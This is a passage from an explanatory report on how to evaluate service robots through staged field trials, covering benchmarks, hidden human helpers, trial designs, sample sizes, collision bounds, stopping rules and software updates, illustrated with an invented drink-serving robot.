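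Such differences may be due to chance. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* reports no false alarms in nearly 29 hours of recordings from five young adults, and ten in 214 hours from nine care-facility residents. The residents' movements may have confused the detector. But even at the residents' rate, 29 hours would pass without a false alarm about a quarter of the time. Broadley, Klenk and colleagues (2018) give a better reason to expect problems in real use. Their review of 22 articles on real-world testing, *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology*, notes that systems developed with simulated falls perform poorly on real data.

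Staff workload has to include the work a product creates. If a robot saves waiters an hour of carrying drinks but takes 40 minutes to fill, clean and free when it gets stuck, it saves only 20 minutes. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a study of delivery robots, describes shop staff who had to improvise because hot and cold food did not travel well together and awkward orders did not fit. In a private home, the extra work may fall on a daughter who isn't on a staff rota, so the team should count her time too.

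Refusal rates depend on whom the team counts. In the college hallway trial by Cass and colleagues, the people who completed the robot's task made up 15 per cent of those who engaged with it and 6.5 per cent of everyone who passed it. A low refusal rate may also reflect a lack of alternatives rather than approval. A diner can wave the robot away and call a waiter, while a resident may accept a drink because nobody else is offering one. Some residents cannot refuse in words, so observers at every stage should also count turning away, pushing the robot and leaving the drink untouched.

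### A three-year benchmark of three robots

In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) tried to evaluate three very different robots in a common way as they moved into public spaces in Germany. Pepper, a 120-centimetre humanoid robot, recommended books in a library. A robot made by Angsa collected cigarette ends and bottle caps in a park. A sweeping robot made by Adlatus cleaned a pedestrian underpass at Ulm's main station.

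The work ran from 2023 to 2025 and covered four categories: task fulfilment, interaction quality, safety and economic viability. In Phase 1, the teams running the robots proposed their own measures, which a panel of roboticists, psychologists, safety experts and economists discussed at a workshop in Bonn. The panel then spent a day with each robot in a laboratory or secured area in Phase 2, and a day with each in public operation in Phase 3. Fifteen people from seven institutions served on the panel, with four to seven present at each event.

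| Robot and measure | Laboratory or secured area | Public operation |
|---|---|---|
| Library robot: dialogue success | 35.7%, from one scored interaction | 43.18%, from one scored interaction |
| Underpass robot: coffee spills | 10 of 10 removed | Spread over the floor |
| Underpass robot: pieces of paper | 9 of 10 removed | Removed; no count given |
| Underpass robot: speed | 13.5 m² per minute | 14.5 m² per minute |
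| Park robot: litter laid out by the panel | 7 objects missed in each of two runs | 16 of 23 collected on grass; 15 of 15 on gravel |

The library figures don't show that the robot improved, although they look like progress. The panel gave the robot up to five points for each item on a checklist. The book recommendation counted for 60 per cent of the score, how well the system worked for 20 per cent, and the introduction and farewell for 10 per cent each. In the laboratory, the robot lost points partly because it could not add books to a list or read the list back. In the library, the scored visitor was looking for a particular book. The robot often misunderstood commands, failed to say where the book was and never reached its farewell.

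Each percentage therefore describes one conversation, and the two people wanted different things. The scores differ by about 7.5 points, less than the weight of the farewell alone. The same robot could easily produce a gap that large with two visitors on the same afternoon.

The underpass robot's speed rose as its cleaning got worse, because the measure counted the floor area it covered, whether or not it left the floor clean. A manager who saw only the speed would have thought the robot had improved. Memmesheimer and colleagues do not say why the robot spread the coffee. The public run covered almost twice the area and added broken glass and paper cups. The robot may also have changed between runs, as the researchers did not record its software versions.

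The remaining categories yielded little comparable data. For interaction quality, the project teams drew up a checklist for all three robots but found it too general and had to adapt it to each one. Only panel members filled in the questionnaires during public operation. Passers-by, who mostly kept their distance from the cleaning robots, were not asked for ratings. For economic viability, the teams worked through business planning methods and reported what they learned without comparing costs or income.

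The safety tests found problems before the robots began operating in public. The park robot's camera failed to detect a thin chrome pipe that stood in for the leg of a charcoal grill, although the robot's certified protection relied on its bumper, not the camera. The underpass robot passed its tests for obstacles, emergency stopping and stairs. The panel then ran no safety tests in Phase 3, reasoning that nobody had changed the robots. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement elsewhere that the robots were under continuous development. Even an unchanged robot would have met hazards in a public park that the secured area lacked.

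### Two counts from one park run

The park robot's longest public run lasted 41 minutes and took place on a lawn in front of the Glyptothek museum in Munich. Panel members had scattered a counted set of cigarette ends and bottle caps beforehand. The total was 23 items in their evaluation and 219 in the robot's log for the same run.

| | Cigarette ends | Bottle caps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's items that the robot collected | 10 | 6 | 16 |
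| Panel's items that it missed | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| All the panel's items | 13 | 10 | 23 |
| Items collected according to the robot's log | 206 | 13 | 219 |

The 23 items include seven that the robot missed, so the panel's figure for collected litter is 16. The panel counted only its own items within a designated area. Most of the other items in the log were cigarette ends that visitors had dropped across the whole lawn. The software also mistook some similar-looking objects, such as rotten leaves, for cigarette ends, and the log does not record how often.

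The panel's count gives a success rate of 16 out of 23, or 70 per cent, but the log can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how much litter was on the lawn. A robot that picked up 219 pieces out of 250 and one that picked up 219 out of 2,000 would have identical logs. The log still helps with planning, since it shows roughly how much a robot has to pick up in a real park and how soon someone must empty it.

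The robot's 70 per cent success rate depends on the conditions at the site. Most of its seven misses happened because it steered around people, and some bottle caps had sunk into the grass. In a second run, on gravel with nobody in the way, it collected all 15 items. Anyone comparing the park with another site would need to know the surface and the number of people at each, as well as the success rate.

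The word "total" also appears to mean different things in the Munich and Stuttgart results. In Munich, it includes both collected and missed items. In the secured area in Stuttgart, it equals the number of cigarette ends and bottle caps alone and appears to leave out the missed objects, which were mostly rubber bands and cable ties. A reader who divided by the total in both cases would compare two different rates.

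### Why operational records may not support a claim

The park log is an example of a wider problem that Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. Organisations collect data to find faults, satisfy regulators or investigate accidents, and people later use it to claim that one system performs better than another. The paper's main example is self-driving cars. Companies testing them in California had to report their mileage and disengagements, the occasions when a car stops driving itself and a person takes over. A company may have few disengagements because its car is better or because it chose easier roads.

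US federal crash reports do not include the distance driven, so a company with more cars on the road will tend to report more crashes even if its cars are just as safe as other companies'. Companies also differ in how much they can find out about a crash, and several reports may describe the same crash.

Lin and colleagues identify five ways data can fail to match a claim, and the park log has all five problems. The log counts objects the robot picked up, while the city wants a clean lawn. It leaves out how much litter the robot could have picked up. It covers only one lawn on one day. It depends on software that confuses leaves with cigarette ends, and it comes from the project whose robot is being tested.

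As a remedy, they propose an evaluation contract, which is a written statement of the claim and of what the data must contain to support it. For the drink-serving robot, the claim might be that during restaurant lunches, the new prompts lead to fewer wrong drinks per 100 orders begun than the old prompts, as judged by an observer who does not know which prompts are in use. To test this claim, the engineers must log every order that a customer begins, including abandoned ones, because orders that were never logged cannot be recovered later.

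The argument comes from a position paper with no new measurements, and the paper calls for further investigation of how far the contract works outside driving. It also describes logs as valuable for finding faults. The inspection robot's long deployment in *AutoInspect* supports this. It exposed a fault that a day with an expert panel might have missed, because the fault appeared only after heat had built up and slowed the robot's processor.

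Care records have similar weaknesses, which matters if a team uses them as the known truth when testing a fall detector. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), a report by the inspector general of the US health department, compared what happened to nursing-home residents with the assessments that homes must submit. The unreported 43 per cent were falls that had put residents in hospital. The assessments feed into public quality scores, which may give homes a reason not to report falls. HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* found a larger gap in home care for the same kind of serious fall.

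Suppose 100 such falls happened in each setting, and a detector caught them all and raised no false alarms. If the team checked its alerts against these records, 43 would look like false alarms in the nursing homes and more than 50 would in home care. A nursing home's own incident book may be more complete than its official assessments, but the team would have to check that first, for example by comparing the book with a sample of days when an observer was present.

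### Counting the people who help

Human help can also inflate success rates, and the helpers may be thousands of miles away. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), concerns a company whose voice system takes orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto told investors that the system had "non-intervention" rates above 95 per cent. According to the SEC, this meant only that restaurant staff had not intervened.

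In the first version of Presto's own technology, off-site workers in countries including the Philippines and India entered every order. In a more advanced version, piloted from June 2023, they entered about 70 per cent of orders. If any human help had counted as intervention, the share of orders completed without intervention would have been zero for the first version and about 30 per cent for the later one. Presto settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

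Presto's definition suits a restaurant owner who wants to free staff for other work and so cares mainly about whether they have to step in. But it gives a false picture of what the software can do alone, which matters when a product moves to a home where the connection may fail or the user does not want a stranger listening.

Helpers can be hidden on site as well. In *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, operators followed delivery robots along their routes, hid in nearby buildings while customers collected their orders, and came out only if a customer struggled. The researchers call this "staged autonomy", in the theatrical sense. A customer survey would have recorded satisfaction with a robot that seemed to work without help.

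Some definitions leave out helpers without any intention to mislead. *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) reports on two robots that led memory exercises with people who have dementia. For one robot, 84.82 per cent of interactions ran without technical interruption or manual intervention by researchers, and for the other, 100 per cent did. That definition does not mention caregivers, so an interaction can still count as uninterrupted if a caregiver repeats a question or encourages the person to answer. The 100 per cent therefore does not show that a person living alone could use the robot.

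A team should therefore report two success rates, one with human help and one without. Suppose the drink-serving robot delivers the right drink in 190 of 200 orders, and a remote operator stepped in on 60 of those 190. Its success rate is 95 per cent with help and 65 per cent without. The second figure is a minimum, because the robot might have got some of those 60 orders right if the operator had waited. The team can narrow the uncertainty by logging, before the operator acts, what the software would have done.

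The report should also include who the helpers were, where they sat, which functions they controlled, what they could see and how long they took to respond. Wizard of Oz studies often omit these details. Of the studies that *Achieving Interaction Fluidity in a Wizard-of-Oz Robotic System* (2026) reviews, only three discuss the delay between a request and the robot's action. Many leave it unclear whether the helper saw through the robot's camera or could see the whole room. A helper who can see the whole room may notice an empty glass outside the robot's view, an advantage the finished product will not have.

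*Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) is a good example of how to report a test. Following guidelines by the roboticist Laurel Riek, it describes what the robot could do and states that the experimenter acted as the "wizard", the person controlling the robot remotely. It also discloses that the robot malfunctioned once and that the researchers repeated the experiment. Without that disclosure, the results would have left out a failure.

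Remote control can also change a product's safety. The park robot in the German benchmark had a target speed of 0.3 metres per second when it drove itself. It moved faster under remote control, and the panel found that its force of impact then exceeded the acceptable level. A team that lets an operator take over when the robot has trouble has to test that mode separately and record how many minutes the robot spends in it.

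In an experiment reported in *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (2026), viewers estimated a robot's abilities more accurately when a simple factual note told them about remote control or computer-generated images. A care-home manager watching a video from the restaurant trial needs the same kind of note.

### Fixed measures or a shared procedure?

Memmesheimer and colleagues conclude that teams can reuse the procedure for choosing and documenting measures from one use to another, but not a fixed set of measures. They would keep the four categories, have each team describe its use case in a common format, and require it to justify every measure and document every change. They would compare numbers directly only between sufficiently similar cases and would not let good results in other categories offset a safety failure.

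Their results support the negative half of this conclusion. Counting coffee spills is irrelevant to a library robot, and the shared checklist for interaction quality did not work until the teams adapted it. The positive half has less support. The same panel applied the procedure to three robots in one German funding programme, and nobody has shown that another group following it would reach similar measures. They say the proposal needs validation in further deployments. The proposal also goes beyond what they did, since they lacked the software versions needed to tell whether each robot had changed between phases.

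Another risk of a procedure without fixed measures is that a company could follow every step, justify each choice in writing, and still choose measures that favor its product. Presto's executives, for example, could have given a justification for counting only restaurant staff. Asking for a justification makes such a choice visible, but someone outside the company is still needed to object to it.

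The case against fixed measures is also weaker for staged field testing than for the German benchmark, because the stages all test the same product. The drink-serving robot takes orders in the restaurant, the care home and the flat, so "wrong drinks per 100 orders begun" makes sense in all three. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' advice to carry core measures through every stage fits this situation better, and the team could not calculate a retained effect without those measures.

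The procedure is still useful for measures that only one setting needs. Restaurant staff may want to know how long each table waits, and care staff may want to know how much each resident drinks in a day. The team can add these measures with a written reason, without changing the seven core definitions. If it must change a core definition, for example because observers cannot stay in a private home, it should use both the old and new methods during the last weeks in the care home. It will then know how much of any later difference comes from the change in method.

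## Deciding whether the redesign held and whether to move on

At the end of each stage, the team has to decide whether the new prompts still reduce errors and whether the robot is safe enough for the next setting. The team needs to compare the new prompts with the old ones for the first decision, and needs a record of harms over many hours for the second. It should decide what results it will accept for both before the stage begins.

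### Keeping a comparator at every stage

An error rate for the new prompts is hard to interpret without one for the old prompts from the same setting, so the team has to test both at every stage. It should decide at random who gets which version, which it can do in four ways.

| Design | What happens | When it is feasible | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment by table | The robot picks a version at random for each table | Customers come and go and rarely meet both versions | Customers may learn from the version at the next table |
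| Random assignment by site | Each care home uses one version throughout | Many sites take part | Needs many more orders |
| Crossover | Each site uses both versions, in random order | The team can undo the change | Habits from one version may affect the other |
| Stepped wedge | All sites start with the old version and switch to the new one on random dates | The company is introducing the product site by site anyway | Other changes over time can look like an effect |

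Residents in a care-home lounge overhear one another. A resident who learns from a neighbour's order to ask for one thing at a time may do so even when the robot uses the old prompts. This contamination makes the two versions look more alike than they are. The team can avoid it by randomly assigning a single version to each home, a design called a cluster randomised trial.

Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, recommend cluster randomization only when it is necessary. Contamination always shrinks the difference between versions, but recruiting people after lots are drawn can distort it in either direction. A manager who knows that her home has the new prompts might sign up only the residents most likely to do well with them. The team should therefore enrol residents before drawing lots.

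Crossover trials suit the prompts because the team can switch software back but could not undo staff training. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* (McKenzie, Taljaard and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in 50 intensive care units that compared two kinds of drug for preventing stress ulcers. Half the units used one kind for six months and then the other, and the rest used them in the opposite order, so a bad winter would not favour either kind.

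A crossover trial risks carryover from one version to the next. A resident who has spent a month with prompts that read each order back may keep speaking slowly when the old prompts return, which makes the old prompts look better than they are. Taking the robot away for a washout period may help, but some habits will outlast it. Each switch may also confuse a resident with dementia, so the team should use long periods and few switches, or give each home only one version.

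A crossover trial also suits private homes, where participants are few, because it needs fewer people. As *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* explains, each person serves as their own comparison, so in theory the trial can match the precision of one with separate groups using half as many people. The number falls further because one person's results usually vary less than results from different people.

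A stepped-wedge trial makes sense if a company is already supplying ten care homes and its engineers can convert only two a month. Drawing lots for the order takes little effort and gives better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison. But results from the new version come later on average, so the effect of a change in staffing or the weather could be mistaken for an effect of the prompts. The team should therefore compare homes that have switched with homes that have not during the same month. Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues (2015), in *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, warn against choosing the design because the benefit seems obvious. If researchers are introducing a product mainly to study it, only real doubt about its benefit can justify making some sites wait.

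Sometimes the old design is too dangerous to use at the next stage. If the old prompts have led the robot to serve sweetened juice to people with diabetes, the team cannot use them with residents just for comparison. It can compare the new prompts with ordinary service by care staff instead, but the result will not be a retained effect, because the laboratory improvement was measured against the old prompts. The team can partly link the two comparisons by testing old prompts, new prompts and waiters together in the restaurant, where mistakes are easier to correct.

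### How much of the improvement is left

The figures in this table are invented. They show errors per 100 orders for both sets of prompts at each stage, and the retained effect in points. One point is one error per 100 orders.

| Stage | Old prompts | New prompts | Fall in errors | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 20 | 10 | 10 points | 1 |
| Restaurants | 26 | 18 | 8 points | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8 |
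| Care homes | 34 | 31 | 3 points | 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3 |
| Private homes | 25 | 26 | −1 point (a rise) | −1 ÷ 10 = −0.1 |

The redesign kept most of its benefit in restaurants, lost most of it in care homes and made things slightly worse in private homes. The team should report each stage separately, because the average fall of 3.3 points across the three field stages would suggest a modest benefit everywhere and hide the rise in private homes.

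The retained effect also depends on how accurate the laboratory figure is. If the laboratory test used 196 orders with each version, its 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from about 3 to 17 points. A restaurant fall of 8 points could therefore plausibly be anywhere from less than half the true laboratory effect to nearly three times it.

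The laboratory figure is also more likely to be too high than too low. Companies take a redesign into the field because it tested well, and some redesigns test well partly by luck. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) advises treating published effects as upper bounds for a similar reason. Journals favour significant results, and small studies reach significance mainly when they overestimate the effect. A retained effect of 0.8 may therefore mean that nothing was lost in the restaurant. Before leaving the laboratory, the team could repeat the test on the chosen redesign and divide the field effect by the second result.

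### Why "no significant difference" does not show that the effect held

A company could make the care-home result sound much better. Suppose 68 of 200 orders went wrong with the old prompts and 62 of 200 with the new ones. The error rate fell by 3 percentage points, compared with 10 in the laboratory. The 95 per cent interval for that 7-point difference runs from about −4.5 to 18.5 points, which includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. The company could truthfully write that the improvement "did not differ significantly" from the laboratory result, although the measured improvement was 70 per cent smaller.

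A non-significant result means only that the data do not provide strong evidence of a difference. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) points out that this can happen because any difference is too small to matter, or because the study was too small or its results too variable to detect one. A company that treated non-significance as success would have an incentive to run tiny trials, since with 20 orders per version almost any loss would fail to reach significance.

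The interval for the change in care homes runs from a worsening of about 6 points to an improvement of about 12, so the new prompts may work as well there as in the laboratory, or they may do harm. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends reporting such a result as inconclusive and giving the interval, so that readers can see which important effects remain possible.

To show that an effect held, the team has to rule out a loss large enough to matter. Tomek and colleagues describe equivalence testing, in which researchers first set the largest difference they would consider negligible. They can claim equivalence if the whole 90 per cent interval for the difference lies within that limit in both directions. For drugs, the interval for the ratio of the new product to the reference usually has to lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

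The robot team needs only the lower of the two bounds, because it is not a problem if the prompts work better in restaurants than in the laboratory. It might require errors to fall by at least 5 points, half the laboratory result. If the true fall in restaurants is 8 points, the team needs about 330 orders with each version for an 80 per cent chance of showing any improvement, but about 2,300 with each version for the same chance of showing that the improvement exceeds 5 points.

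Poor trials can also make two versions look equivalent. If waiters rush to help whenever the robot hesitates, they will prevent errors with both sets of prompts, and the difference will shrink. Axelsson (2025) notes in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* that researchers who hope to find no difference may gain from a badly run trial. The intervention counts show whether the robot or the waiters kept the errors down.

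### How many orders, and from how many places

For a fall in errors from 20 to 10 per cent, Naqvi and colleagues give a formula that leads to about 196 orders in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 − 0.10)² = 196

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5 per cent, the chance of finding a difference when none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80 per cent, the chance of finding a ten-point fall if it is real. The middle bracket measures how much results vary from order to order under each version. The final term, the difference the team wants to detect, is squared, so small differences need far more orders. Detecting a fall from 20 to 15 per cent would take about 900 orders in each group.

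Naqvi and colleagues trace the convention of 80 per cent power to a judgement that a false positive is about four times as serious as a missed effect. That weighting suits questions such as whether new prompts help. If the team is testing whether the prompts cause more dangerous mistakes, a missed effect may be the worse error, and the team should choose a higher power.

The formula also assumes that orders are independent, but orders from the same restaurant are not, because they share its noise, menu and waiters. The intraclass correlation measures how alike they are, as the share of total variation that comes from differences between restaurants. It ranges from 0, where two orders from one restaurant are no more alike than two from different restaurants, to 1, where every order in a restaurant has the same outcome and a second order adds no information.

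When each site uses only one version, the team multiplies the number of orders by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of orders per site and ICC is the intraclass correlation.

| | Restaurants | Private homes |
|---|---|---|
| Orders per site (m) | 20 | 100 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Design effect | 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 | 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8 |
| Orders needed per group | 196 × 1.95 ≈ 382 | 196 × 20.8 ≈ 4,077 |
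| Sites needed per group | 382 ÷ 20, rounded up to 20 | 4,077 ÷ 100, rounded up to 41 |

The private homes have a higher correlation because the same one or two people place all the orders. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most intraclass correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, so this example is at the top of the usual range. The team can check the assumption in the first homes before it sets the size of the trial.

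Collecting more than 100 orders from each home would barely reduce the number of homes needed. Even with unlimited orders per home, the team would need 40 homes per group instead of 41. With only ten orders per home, it would need 55 homes per group, but about a seventh as many orders in total. Hemming and Taljaard therefore advise adding sites rather than enlarging them. They also suggest using 25 per cent more sites if their sizes will vary, which would raise the number of restaurants from 20 to 25 per group.

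Home trials are usually far smaller than 82 homes. A trial that randomly assigns very few sites may be unable to produce a statistically significant result. Six homes can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the most extreme outcome in either direction has a 10 per cent probability by chance. Eight homes can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, which lowers that probability to below 3 per cent. This is why Hemming and Taljaard give eight sites as the minimum. They also recommend special corrections when analysing trials with fewer than about 40 sites.

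A team with few sites should test both versions of the prompts at each site if it can. Each restaurant's noise level then affects both versions, so differences in noise between restaurants largely cancel out in the comparison. The team still needs several sites to find out whether the benefit varies between them.

### What a clean safety record allows

Suppose the robot runs for 300 hours without hitting anybody. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the true collision rate. If collisions occur at a steady rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in 300 hours is e^(−300r). That chance drops to 5 per cent when 300r is about 3, so the 95 per cent upper bound is about 3 ÷ 300, or one collision per 100 hours.

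The true rate may be much lower. But a robot that runs three hours a day runs 1,095 hours a year, so the clean record is compatible with about 11 collisions a year. To bring the upper bound down to one a year, the team would need about 3,285 hours without a collision, which would take three years in one home or about 110 days in ten similar homes.

The bound also depends on the team noticing every collision. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many people they studied and for how long. If the robot's log records only half of all collisions, 300 hours with no recorded collisions gives a bound of one collision per 50 hours rather than one per 100.

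The bound is much weaker for rare situations. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule applies to subgroups as well as whole trials. If people with walkers were near the robot for only 30 of the 300 hours, the upper bound for those hours is one collision per ten hours.

The calculation assumes that future hours will resemble past ones. An alert diner may step back when the robot comes too close, but a frail care home resident may not move in time, so the same robot running the same software could hit residents more often. The 300 restaurant hours give no statistical bound for the care home unless the team can justify a link between the two settings.

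*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates what old evidence might be worth after such a change. In its example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer conditions in the same city, and an assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. On the paper's assumptions, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in winter can replace only about 120 in summer, even though the car has not changed and the new conditions are probably easier.

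Staged field testing usually moves towards people who find errors harder to avoid, which is the less favourable direction. A team that moves from restaurants to care homes therefore has no good reason to apply even this discounted credit for collisions. It should start a new count, but use the robot's faults seen in the restaurant to decide where helpers should stand.

### Predicting results for a different group of users

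Error rates for each group of users can help the team predict the overall error rate at the next stage. Suppose the robot gets 10 per cent of orders wrong for people without hearing loss and 40 per cent wrong for people with it, and everyone orders equally often. If 5 per cent of restaurant customers have hearing loss, the overall error rate there is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 40 = 11.5 per cent. If 60 per cent of care-home residents have hearing loss, the rate there is 0.40 × 10 + 0.60 × 40 = 28 per cent.

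This calculation, called reweighting, shows that errors can more than double even though the robot performs the same as before for each group. The team can also reweight the improvement. If the new prompts prevent 8.4 errors per 100 orders for people who hear well and none for people with hearing loss, the improvement will be about 8.0 points in the restaurant and 3.4 in the care home. This is close to the invented example, where the improvement fell from 8 points to 3. A team that saw such results by group would keep the new prompts and work on making them easier to hear.

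The accuracy of the prediction depends on the data from the smaller group. Among 200 restaurant orders, about ten would come from people with hearing loss. If four of those went wrong, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that group's error rate would run from about 12 to 74 per cent, and the predicted error rate for the care home would range from about 11 to 48 per cent. Inviting more customers with hearing loss to the restaurant trial would narrow these ranges at little extra risk.

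Reweighting fails if a condition never occurred at the earlier stage. If no diner had dementia, the team has no error rate for that group to reweight, and a larger restaurant sample will not supply one. Suppose 20 per cent of residents have dementia and the team expects an error rate of 28 per cent for everyone else. The overall error rate could then be anywhere from 22 per cent, if the robot gets every order from residents with dementia right, to 42 per cent, if it gets them all wrong.

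The prediction can also be wrong when the pilot included every group. The team measured the 40 per cent error rate for people with hearing loss in a restaurant, where they often had a companion who could repeat the question. In a care-home lounge, the rate may be higher because there are no companions, or lower because the room is quieter. The prediction is therefore useful for planning the care-home trial but cannot replace it.

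### Advance and stopping rules

The advance rule combines these calculations into a decision. Here is an invented rule for moving the drink-serving robot from restaurants to care homes, based on 400 orders with each version.

| | Advance | Extend the stage | Return to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Fall of at least 5 points, with the 90% interval wholly above zero | Any other result, up to a maximum set beforehand | 90% interval wholly below 5 points, or no pass at the maximum |
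| Safety | No collision with a person in 300 observed hours | No collision so far, but fewer hours | Any collision with a person |
| Coverage | At least 50 orders from people with hearing loss | Fewer than 50 | Not applicable |

The robot has to pass every row, so fewer wrong drinks cannot make up for a collision. In the invented example, the fall of 8 points in restaurants has a 90 per cent interval from about 3 to 13, so the robot passes the benefit row. The fall of 3 points in care homes has an interval from about −5 to 11, so the same rule would require more data before any move to private homes.

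The rule will sometimes lead to the wrong decision, and the team should work out how often before adopting it. With 400 orders per version, a redesign with a true fall of 8 points would pass the benefit test about 85 per cent of the time. One with a true fall of 5 points would pass about half the time, and one with no effect about 5 per cent. These figures assume a single analysis. If the team extends the stage and tests again, it has to allow for the extra chance of a false pass.

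A statistician can't say whether 5 points is the right threshold. Axelsson describes a common guideline for medical trials that compare a new treatment with an established one. Researchers set the largest acceptable loss at no more than half the lower end of the interval for the established treatment's benefit. A similar calculation for the prompts would halve the laboratory's lower limit of 3 points to 1.5. Care staff might not think such a small improvement is worth any disruption, so the team should ask them what difference would matter.

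For safety, the team needs enough confidence for the next stage, not proof that the robot will do no harm for the rest of its life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains the reasoning with aircraft. About 1,000 test flights cannot justify confidence in the tens of millions of flights that a successful aircraft type will make, but they may contribute to confidence in the first six months with a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, they support confidence in the next six with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar approach for self-driving cars, called confidence bootstrapping.

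The robot team could likewise approve a limited next step. If the collision rate is at most one per 100 hours and conditions are similar, the team can expect, on average, at most 0.6 collisions in a supervised 60-hour trial, compared with 11 in a year of daily use. The team might accept the trial with a helper ready to stop the robot, but reject a year of use without a helper.

Stopping rules need to apply while a stage is running. For the worst harms, one event should be enough to halt the trial. For example, if the robot serves plain water to a resident who needs thickened drinks, the team should halt the trial whether or not the resident drinks it. Any member of care staff should also be able to stop the robot without having to show that it has broken a rule.

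For less serious events, the team can decide to stop after a set number. Suppose it can accept a near miss in 1 per cent of orders but not in 10 per cent, and it decides to stop after three near misses in the first 50 orders. It would stop unnecessarily about 1 per cent of the time if the true rate were 1 per cent, and would stop about 89 per cent of the time if the true rate were 10 per cent.

Stopping early for success is riskier. If a team tests for a benefit after each of five equal batches of orders and stops as soon as it gets a significant result, a useless redesign will appear to work about 14 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. McKenzie and colleagues therefore say researchers should report interim analyses, stopping guidelines and why a trial ended.

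After a collision, engineers will usually find a cause, fix it and want to restart the count of collision-free hours. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, who found it more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. Suppose the robot hits someone after 100 hours, and the team wants to show that the rate is at most one collision per 100 hours. It would need 300 collision-free hours if it restarted the count, but keeping the collision in the record raises the total to about 474 hours, which means 374 more without another collision.

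Under this simple calculation, however, keeping the record is not always stricter. If the collision comes after 200 hours, the team needs only 274 more hours, fewer than it would need if it started again. The team can avoid this problem by requiring the larger of the two numbers of additional hours.

### Updates between stages

Engineers usually change a product during the months that staged testing takes. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat the software version as part of the context in which evidence was collected, alongside weather and traffic. Their calculation covers only cases where the conditions change and the software stays the same, and they leave software updates to future work. A team that changes both the robot and the setting between stages cannot tell which change caused a new result.

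The simplest policy is to freeze the software during each stage and make changes between stages. Before the next stage, the team should work out which results each update could affect. If the steering code changes, earlier collision-free hours no longer count, but the comparison of prompts probably still holds. A new speech recogniser affects errors and may affect safety too, if the robot responds to somebody shouting "stop".

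Some updates cannot wait until a stage ends. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that leaving a system unchanged may be riskier than updating it, for example if engineers discover a critical flaw. It recommends reviewing and reissuing the safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, after every design change. If the team has to repair a flaw during a stage, it should make the repair in both the old-prompt and new-prompt versions and report results from before and after the repair separately.

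The team can run both versions of a part on the same input if that part only interprets information. *Controlled Update of Software Components* (2021) proposes this for patched and unpatched programs. Engineers record how long the two versions run before their outputs differ, investigate each difference, and use the recorded times to estimate when the next difference will appear. They stop the parallel run when another difference seems unlikely within a chosen period, such as the time until the next patch. The team could compare two speech recognisers this way by running both on the same orders. The prompts would still need a live comparison because they change what people say.

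If a supplier hosts the robot's language model, the supplier may update it during a trial. The team should ask for a fixed version and, to detect any update, replay the same recorded orders every day and check whether the answers change.

A series of small updates can also undo the original improvement. Suppose the team accepts each update if it makes no more than 2 additional errors per 100 orders compared with the previous version. After five updates, the robot could make 10 more errors per 100 orders than the redesign did, and the laboratory improvement would be gone. Axelsson describes the same drift in medicine, where a new treatment can be accepted for being nearly as good as the current one, even though the current one was only nearly as good as the treatment before it. The team should keep the version that passed the laboratory test and compare every update with it.

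### Monitoring after release

Once the product is on sale, there is usually no longer a comparator, and the users change. Morley and colleagues recommend remeasuring performance at set intervals because data, users and working practices change. For the robot, this could mean checking a sample of orders each month and recording how many came from people with hearing loss. If errors rise from 28 to 31 per cent while the share of residents with hearing loss rises from 60 to 70 per cent, the change in residents alone explains the increase.

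Morley and colleagues also want developers to define failure and plan for a product's removal before problems arise. The plan should cover the loss of technical support, for instance if the company goes out of business. A care home that has reduced its drinks rounds because of the robot needs to know who will serve drinks the morning after the robot is removed. Morley and colleagues suggest a sunset clause for systems that keep changing and are hard to monitor, which would allow use for a short period and then require new validation.

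### Judging someone else's claim

Suppose a company tells a care home that its redesigned robot "halved errors in the field, with no safety incidents". The manager could ask these questions.

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| What did the redesign have to beat at this stage? | The company compares field results for the new design with laboratory results for the old one |
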